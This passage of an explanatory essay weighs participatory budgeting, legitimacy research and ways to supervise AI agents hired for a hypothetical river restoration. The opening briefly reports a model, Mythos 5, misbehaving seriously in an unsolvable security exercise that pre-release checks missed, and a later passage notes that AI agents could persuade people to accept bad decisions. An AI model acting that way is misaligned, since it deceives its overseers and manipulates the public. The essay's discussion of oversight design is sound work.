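The region can't test a model as thoroughly as its developer can, so it will be tempted to rely on the developer's safety report. The Mythos 5 case is a reason for caution, since Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Those checks had never included a security exercise that had no solution within its limits and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. Anthropic has since added one, but it expects other gaps to remain and considers predicting a model's behaviour in actual use an unsolved research problem.

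Test results for one model also may not hold for the next, as the difference between Mythos 5 and the two newer models shows. The region should name the model in its contract and require a new review before the supplier replaces it, even if the supplier calls the change an upgrade. The region also needs evidence that the model is good at restoring rivers, because a model that passes every safety test may still do this badly.

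### A supervision plan for the river

The region could divide the 25 million into four stages.

| Stage | Money (millions) | What has to happen before the region releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and design | 2 | The agents pass the residents' test cases |
| Trial on one kilometre | 5 | An ecologist publishes a year of counts, and an engineer confirms that the plan won't worsen floods downstream |
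| Main work | 15 | Wildlife does better in the trial stretch than in a similar stretch left alone |
| Upkeep for ten years | 3 | Inspectors accept the main work, then publish a report each year |

Suppose the plan has a one-in-four chance of failing on this river, and the trial would reveal this. Stopping after a failed trial would save 18 million, so the expected saving is 4.5 million. But running the trial first would delay the project by at least a year. The region should reserve the full 25 million from the start, because New York's agencies wouldn't begin work on money that might not arrive. It should also decide in advance where unspent money goes. Under equal shares, each of the 25 river supporters paid a million, so if the project stops after the trial, each could carry 0.72 million into the next vote. A rule like this would have made Kraków's Wi-Fi money less contentious.

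The ecologist should work for the region, with a fee that doesn't depend on the result. The ecologist should also measure an untouched stretch at the same time, because a wet spring may help fish everywhere, and the agents shouldn't get credit for that.

This comparison would help fix a flaw in the draft mandate, which requires the agents to stop if fish counts fall two years running. Suppose the river is stable and the counts vary only by chance. Any three yearly counts can then come in six equally likely orders, one of which is two falls in a row, so they have a one-in-six chance of triggering the rule. Over ten yearly counts, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 77%. A better rule would stop the work if counts in the restored stretch fell well below those in the untouched one for two years. That is too slow for an emergency, so a large number of dead fish should halt the work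 the same day.

The work also has to be safe to stop. A half-removed weir may be more dangerous than a whole weir or none, so the plan for each stage should identify the points where work can safely stop. People should make the decisions that would be hard to undo, such as removing a weir, buying land or releasing money for the next stage. Each of these decisions needs a named official, and the agents should wait if that person doesn't answer.

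The project should also have a public log of what the agents did, who approved it, what it cost and which model they ran on. The agents shouldn't be able to edit the software that keeps the log. At 200 decisions a day, the log would grow by 73,000 entries a year, too many for anyone to read in full. So each month a few residents could pick 20 entries at random and check in person whether they match the work.

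Random checks will miss things that people living by the river notice immediately. A farmer whose field has started to flood needs to be able to phone someone who doesn't work for the supplier. That person should be able to pause work in one place for a few days, but a complaint shouldn't stop the whole project, because then anyone who disliked it could halt it for good by complaining every week.

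### Why the mandate has to change, but not too easily

The mandate will last for more than ten years, and some of it will turn out to be wrong. The survey may find poisonous mud, or nobody may bid for the work. People may also change their minds, for better reasons than those behind day-to-day shifts in opinion surveys. If three of the region's 100 voters move away or die each year and newcomers replace them, about a quarter of the electorate after ten years will never have voted on the river.

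Making the decision easy to change also has drawbacks. Suppose opponents can force a vote every year on cancelling the restoration, and have a 10% chance of winning each time. The project has about a one-in-three chance of surviving ten votes, because the opponents need to win only once. Contractors will charge more to cover that risk.

Łódź, Poland, shows how revising the rules can both solve problems and create them. *The Evolution of Participatory Budgets in Polish Local Governments* (Piasecki and Sokołowicz, 2026) describes how the city kept rewriting its rules over eleven cycles. After activists complained that schools and other public institutions had too much influence, the city moved school projects into a citywide pool, and education's share of the winning projects fell from more than a quarter to 8 of 247. But the city also banned projects on state-owned land, then allowed them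 again two cycles later, and it dropped citywide projects for a single year. These changes shut out people who had spent months on proposals that were no longer eligible.

### Four ways to revise a decision

Authority granted for a fixed term ends unless someone renews it. This works well for the agents' permissions, which could expire every year so that nobody has to win an argument to switch the agents off, but badly for construction, because a riverbank that is only half cleared when the term ends will wash away. The upkeep money should therefore continue even if the agents' authority lapses.

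Repeat votes let new voters have a say, but an ordinary majority vote on whether to continue would undo the proportional result. The river restoration and the archive together cost 40 million, the same as the flood defences. The 60 voters who wanted the defences could cancel both projects before work starts and build the defences instead. They would keep their drug programme and tutoring service, and the other 40 voters would get nothing. If the region wants to vote again, it should ask the river restoration's supporters whether they would rather spend their remaining share on something else. The stopping conditions and the courts, rather than this vote, should protect other people from harm.

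A standing citizens' panel, like East Belgium's permanent council, can respond faster than an electorate and learn enough to question an engineer. It could adjust the fish measure or approve a different way to remove the mud. A panel of 12, drawn in proportion to the region's three groups, would have about seven members from the sixty, three river supporters and two archive supporters. The seven would be a majority and could gradually weaken the measures until the restoration achieved very little, so the panel should have no power over the goal or the budget. Members also come to know the officials and the supplier, which is a reason to replace a third of the panel every six months.

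Supermajorities are most useful for irreversible steps. If removing the old weir required two thirds of the voters, a narrow and perhaps temporary majority couldn't destroy it. But 34 people could then keep the weir forever, and if it stops the last fish from reaching their spawning ground, leaving it in place is irreversible too. A supermajority rule favors doing nothing, which may not be the safe choice on a dying river. The region should first look for a trial it can reverse, such as opening the weir's gates for two seasons, and vote after everyone has seen the result.

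### Agreements worth making early

Waiting for more information usually improves a decision, but the researcher Fin Moorhouse argued in 2026 that some agreements are worth making before people know more. Insurance works this way. Suppose the poisonous mud has to go into a pit on either the north or south bank of the river, and the pit will reduce the value of the homes there by 10 million. Until the survey is finished, each bank has an even chance of getting the pit. Residents of both banks might gladly agree now to split the loss, because each side would rather pay 5 million for certain than risk losing 10 million. If they wait and the survey results put the pit on the north bank, residents of the south bank will have no selfish reason to sign.

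The same reasoning supports choosing the aggregation rule before anyone knows who will be in the majority. The sixty would be much more willing to accept equal shares if they thought they might be among the fifteen next time.

This works only while people are uncertain. The town downstream already knows which way the water flows, so it has nothing to gain from a deal that treats its risk as a matter of chance. Today's children will have to live with terms they didn't agree to. An early agreement can also be based on a bad guess, and if the loss turns out to be 100 million, the south bank may be unable to pay its half.

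The two banks could deal with the last problem by capping what either has to pay and agreeing to renegotiate above the cap. They shouldn't allow renegotiation just because one side has learned that it was lucky, since the agreement exists to cover that case. They can settle how to share the loss now but leave the method of digging open until after the survey, since neither bank gains from committing to one earlier.

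## Judging whether the public has reason to accept the result

Under equal shares, the region's sixty get the drug programme and the tutoring service but not the flood defences. Suppose the river floods two years later and ruins some of their homes. The owners will want a better reason to accept the decision than having lost a vote.

A decision is legitimate if even the people who lost have reason to accept it. Political scientists often distinguish input, throughput and output legitimacy, which cover who had a say, how well the process worked and what came of it. They use a separate term, perceived legitimacy, for whether people actually accept the decision. An outsider could therefore ask whether the region's procedure was fair, its results were good and the losers accepted them.

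A decision can pass one of these tests and fail another. If an official had quietly struck the river restoration from the ballot, its 25 supporters might have accepted the result because they didn't know. The flood is a bad outcome, but it doesn't make the vote unfair if everyone saw the agents' flood forecasts before voting. If officials held the forecasts back until afterward, the owners would have a real grievance even if the river never flooded.

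The tests also need different evidence. Rules, records and proofs can show whether a procedure is fair. To judge outcomes, researchers have to compare places that used a procedure with similar places that didn't. Surveys measure acceptance, but a procedure can be unfair even if most voters call it fair.

### Health spending and infant deaths in Brazil

Brazil is a good place to study the outcomes of participatory budgeting because its cities adopted it at different times, some dropped it and most never tried it. In *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality*, Gonçalves (2013) followed about 3,650 areas, most of them single municipalities, from 1990 to 2004. She compared changes in the areas that adopted participatory budgeting with changes elsewhere over the same years, so lasting differences between areas, such as geography, don't distort the result.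 She also adjusted for the mayor's party, budget size and trends in each state.

The areas that adopted participatory budgeting were richer, more urban and better educated to begin with, so Gonçalves repeated the analysis, first with areas of similar income or education, then with only areas that adopted it at some point.

| Areas in the comparison | Change in the budget share of health and sanitation (percentage points) | Change in infant deaths per 1,000 |
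|---|---|---|
| All areas | +3.3 | −2 |
| Adopters and similar areas | about +2 | −1 |
| Adopters only | +1.2 | −1 |

Total spending per person hardly changed, so the cities took the money from other uses, especially housing and urban works. The shift fits what residents asked for at the meetings, where sewers and drains regularly ranked near the top. Poor sanitation kills infants, so a fall in deaths is plausible. The estimates amount to two to four fewer deaths a year in a city with 2,000 infants.

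But the effects shrink as the comparison gets stricter. In the last two rows, the fall in infant deaths is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large up to one time in ten.

*Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions* (Touchton and Wampler, 2013) uses data from 1989 to 2008 on the 253 Brazilian cities with at least 100,000 people. It matches cities that used participatory budgeting with others of similar size, wealth, politics and location. The cities that used it spent an estimated 6% more on health and sanitation and had 11% fewer infant deaths. Those that had used it for eight years or more had 19% fewer infant deaths than those that had used it for less than four. An earlier study by Boulding and Wampler, which covered 1991 to 2000, had found no dramatic improvement in well-being.

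Neither later study can rule out that the same mayors did other things for health. A mayor who gives poor neighbourhoods a say in the budget may also run better clinics, and Brazil was expanding a national programme of family health teams at the same time. The stronger results after eight years may partly reflect which cities kept going, since governments short of money or support were probably more likely to stop.

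Many Brazilian programmes also gave poorer neighbourhoods more money per head, and residents elected delegates who checked that the work got done. A city that only lets people vote online for projects from a list shouldn't expect the same results.

### Small budgets and uneven turnout

Brazilian residents also decided on larger sums. Touchton and Wampler put the share at 10% to 100% of capital spending, and more than 15% of a city's whole budget. Polish law requires only 0.5% in major cities, and Boston's $2 million is less than 0.05% of a city budget of more than $4 billion. Even a fair vote on so little money can't do much to reduce infant deaths.

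Even in Brazil, participatory budgeting has become harder to fund. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* argues that new laws reduced mayors' discretion over their budgets. If that is right, cities may have dropped the procedure without residents or mayors turning against it.

Turnout in Porto Alegre grew once people saw results. According to Gonçalves, fewer than 1,000 people a year came to the first meetings in 1989 and 1990. Attendance rose to 8,000 in 1992, after the city had built some of what they asked for, and to more than 20,000 a year by around 2000. That was still under 2% of the city's residents, although smaller Brazilian towns often reached 20%.

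In Warsaw, turnout fell instead, from about 167,000 voters in the first citywide round in 2014 to fewer than 100,000 in 2019. The novelty may have worn off, or people may have given up after their projects lost or stalled. A city can't tell which explanation is right from turnout figures, but it could ask former voters why they stopped.

Low turnout matters less if the people who vote resemble those who don't. The meetings in Porto Alegre had an unusual bias. In 2002, attendees were poorer than the average resident and more often female, retired and sympathetic to the Workers' Party, which governed the city. The councillors they elected were typically above the city's average in education or income. The attendees' lower incomes probably helped sewers win. A middle-class resident might reasonably object to this bias toward poorer residents if the meetings controlled the entire budget.

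A rise in trust is weak evidence of success without a comparison group, though organisers sometimes cite it. Suppose that 40 of the region's 100 voters trust the regional government before the vote and 46 do a year later. If trust in a neighbouring region rose from 41 to 46 without a vote, the procedure explains about one of the six points, which could easily be chance in a group of 100. Surveying only participants makes the evidence weaker still, because the people who trust the government least probably didn't take part.

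### Which rules people find fair

In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) asked 180 students in Zurich to vote on 24 fictional city projects using six kinds of ballot. The students found it easiest to tick as many projects as they liked, but recommended this ballot least. They preferred ranking five projects or dividing ten points among five, mostly because they could show which projects they cared about most.

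The researchers next showed the students two sets of winning projects, one from the greedy rule and one from equal shares, without naming the rules. Most students (87%) considered the equal shares result fairer. Some students then read how the two rules work. Only 49% of this group said they understood equal shares well, compared with 87% for the greedy rule, but the group still rated equal shares as fairer and more trustworthy.

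Students tended to call the greedy rule's result fair if their own projects had won, but their fairness ratings under equal shares had no significant connection with how many of their projects won. A region should hope for the second pattern, which suggests that people can lose without feeling cheated. Pournaras (2026), drawing partly on Aarau, similarly reports that even voters who don't win find proportional methods fairer. But the students had nothing at stake, and one of the Zurich researchers, Dominik Peters, had helped invent equal shares.

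People with something to lose may be harder to satisfy. In *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland*, Fricker, Wellings and Zai (2024) used data from four Swiss studies and found that perceived fairness was crucial in both ordinary budget decisions and participatory budgeting, but could not fully make up for a result people disliked. In *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, Arnesen ran two survey experiments and found that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, while having influence over it generally made no difference.

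No procedure should have to make people content with losing. Werner and Marien (2022), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, argue that researchers should compare participation with ordinary decisions by elected representatives instead of with an ideal. The sixty may resent losing their flood defences under equal shares, but they might resent it more if the regional cabinet had dropped the defences in a closed meeting.

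### When an assembly recommends the decision

Members of an assembly often accept its conclusions even when they disagree with them. The National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome* describes a study of this in a 2023 assembly of about 100 people. But those members had taken part in the discussions, while the rest of the public only hears about an assembly afterwards, if at all.

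In *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022), 1,309 Irish adults read about a fictional decision on whether to pay every adult €200 a week. Each first stated their own view and then learned that the decision had gone the other way. Parliament decided in some versions, and voters decided by referendum in others. Some versions also included a citizens' assembly whose recommendation the final decision either followed or overruled. The table gives the average ratings on scales from 0 to 10.

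| Who decided | Assembly | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | None | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament | Overruled | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Parliament | Followed | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Voters | None | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Voters | Overruled | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Voters | Followed | 6.9 | 7.1 |

Across both kinds of decision, an assembly raised fairness ratings by about one point when the decision followed its advice and by about half a point when it didn't. An assembly significantly increased people's willingness to accept the decision only when its advice was followed. A referendum had a larger effect than an assembly on both ratings. The benefits of an assembly were mainly among people who distrust politicians.

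Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, found that ignoring a citizens' assembly can leave a government worse off than never convening one. They gave 3,102 people in Flanders a made-up news story about how the government spent €10 million on transport. In some versions, 50 randomly selected citizens had recommended two measures. Compared with a government that decided alone, one that adopted both measures scored 0.64 points higher for fairness on a seven-point scale, and one that adopted neither scored 0.64 points lower. A government that adopted only one measure also got somewhat less support than one that decided alone.

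The result for partial adoption came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. It is still worrying, because partial adoption is common. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD count of 55 mini-publics. Governments carried out all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some of them in about 50%, and none in about 10%.

The Irish experiment found no such backlash, perhaps because people in Ireland had seen real assemblies lead to major changes and were more willing to forgive a failure. It also included only people on the losing side. Those who read about an overruled assembly learned that a group of well-informed citizens had agreed with them, which may have consoled them. In both experiments, people were reacting to a few paragraphs about a decision that would never affect them.

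### Where four real proposals lost or kept their authority

In 2004 the government of British Columbia, Canada, asked 160 residents, chosen by lot, to spend most of a year studying the province's voting system. They chose a more proportional system by 146 votes to 7, and the government put it to a referendum in May 2005, as it had promised. The proposal won a majority in 77 of 79 districts but failed because it received 57.7% of the overall vote and needed 60%.

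The government set the 60% threshold before the vote, so it didn't cheat. But the threshold decided the result, and the politicians who chose it owed their seats to the old system. The assembly's influence also faded, and only 39% of voters supported the same proposal when the province voted on it again in 2009. The members had worked on the question for months, while many voters knew little about the assembly or its proposal. Lafont worries about this gap between members and everyone else.

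Ireland's 2018 vote on abortion went much better for its assembly. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and the government published an outline of the law it would introduce if voters lifted the ban. Voters therefore knew what would replace it, and 66.4% voted yes. The assembly may deserve only part of the credit, since public support for change had been growing for years. Its work may have mattered most to politicians who had been afraid to take up the subject. The same assembly proposed fixed terms for parliament, but that proposal led to no change.

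In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two constitutional changes that grew out of a later assembly, on gender equality. One would have extended the definition of the family to include "durable relationships" outside marriage, and 67.7% voted against it. The other would have replaced a passage about women's duties in the home with one about care within families, and 73.9% voted against it.

The government had rewritten the assembly's proposals before the vote. The assembly wanted the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community, but under the government's text the state would only "strive" to support care that family members give one another. Disability campaigners objected to this, and many people found the term "durable relationships" unclear. Nobody knows whether the assembly's wording would have passed, but the assembly's authority didn't extend to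 a text its members hadn't approved.

France's climate convention shows the danger of promising too much. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron said he would send its proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. The convention's 150 members, chosen by lot, delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Within days Macron rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways, and said he would take up the other 146. A climate law followed in August 2021.

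Germann and colleagues cite a count in which the government rejected 53% of the proposals and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%, leaving about 15 of the 149 intact. The government reported much higher adoption figures because it included measures it had adopted in part or was still working on. For example, the convention wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half, so the government could count as adopted a proposal that a critic could consider gutted.

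The published percentages therefore give a success rate of 10% if only intact proposals count, or 47% if altered ones count too. Both figures give a minor labelling rule the same weight as a duty to insulate millions of homes. An estimate of how much of the intended cut in emissions survived would be more useful. The members gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. Macron could have avoided some of this anger by promising a vote and a written answer on each proposal, since no president can stop a parliament from amending a bill.

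Iceland's proposed constitution failed because nobody was required to act on it. After the country's banks collapsed in 2008, voters elected 25 people to draft it. The Supreme Court annulled the election over procedural faults, but parliament appointed almost the same people, which gave opponents grounds to object from the start. The group posted its drafts online for comment and unanimously approved the final text in July 2011.

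In October 2012, two thirds of those voting wanted the draft to be the basis of a new constitution. The result was advisory, and turnout was about 49%, so only a third of the electorate voted yes. In Iceland, two successive parliaments have to approve any constitutional change, with an election in between. The first parliament adjourned without a final vote on the draft, and the parties that won the 2013 election had little interest in reviving it.

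These cases are famous, and their subjects differed in popularity, so they can't prove that procedure determined the results. But each failure arose at a step the members didn't control, such as the threshold, the wording or the final vote in parliament, so more careful deliberation wouldn't have prevented it.

### From sewers and constitutions to AI projects

Families in Porto Alegre could see for themselves whether a sewer had reached their street, but the region's voters can't see whether an AI system has searched the right compounds for a drug. A badly run search may look just like an unlucky one. Before the work starts, the region should choose a comparison for the programme, such as what conventional research has achieved for a similar sum. It should also give the programme time, because the benefits in Brazil were largest in cities that had used participatory budgeting for years.

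AI can also make acceptance a less reliable sign that a decision was good. Many of the Zurich students trusted equal shares without fully understanding it, which did no harm because anyone who doubted the result could repeat the count. But if AI agents write each loser a friendly personal explanation, they could make people accept a bad decision as easily as a good one. High satisfaction with AI representatives has the same weakness, especially since the people who tried them lost nothing real. The region should let people hear the best case against a decision from someone who lost before asking whether they accept it.

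Some AI projects also can't be undone. A group that loses a vote on a playground can try again next year, and under a proportional rule it has a good chance of winning something soon, but people who wanted to keep a weir can't get it back in the next round. If the region requires a supermajority for irreversible projects, it should choose the threshold before anyone polls the voters and explain why it picked, say, 60% rather than 55%. British Columbia's 60% threshold shows that the exact number can decide the result.

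Large projects also create larger losses than any of the experiments tested. The Irish respondents who lost a hypothetical referendum still rated their willingness to accept the result at about 7 out of 10. A family that has lost its house will probably be less willing, however good the ballot was. Insurance or compensation would help that family more than further changes to the voting rule.

AI could be most useful between a recommendation and its execution. Agents could draft the law or mandate while an assembly is still meeting, so that its members approve the same text that goes to the vote. The agents could later compare this text with what the government adopts and publish every difference, which would settle much of the French argument about counting. Help with drafting would not have solved Iceland's problem, because Iceland had a finished text but its parliament had no duty to vote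 on it by a certain date.

### A checklist for outsiders

An outsider should ask for a document or figure that answers each of these questions. High satisfaction shouldn't make up for a bad answer about who controlled the options or whether anyone can repeat the count.

- Who could remove or reword an option before the vote, and did they publish their reasons?
- Did everyone with a serious stake have a say, and what protects those who didn't?
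- Did the organisers fix the aggregation rule and any threshold before they knew who was likely to win?
- Can someone with no connection to the organisers repeat the count and get the same result?
- How many people got nothing they voted for, and did the same people lose last time?
- Who had to act on the result, by what date, and what did they change?
- How do the results compare with those of a similar place that decided in the usual way?
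- Do the losers think the process was fair after hearing the case against the decision?
- If the project goes wrong, who can stop it, and what will be impossible to undo by then?
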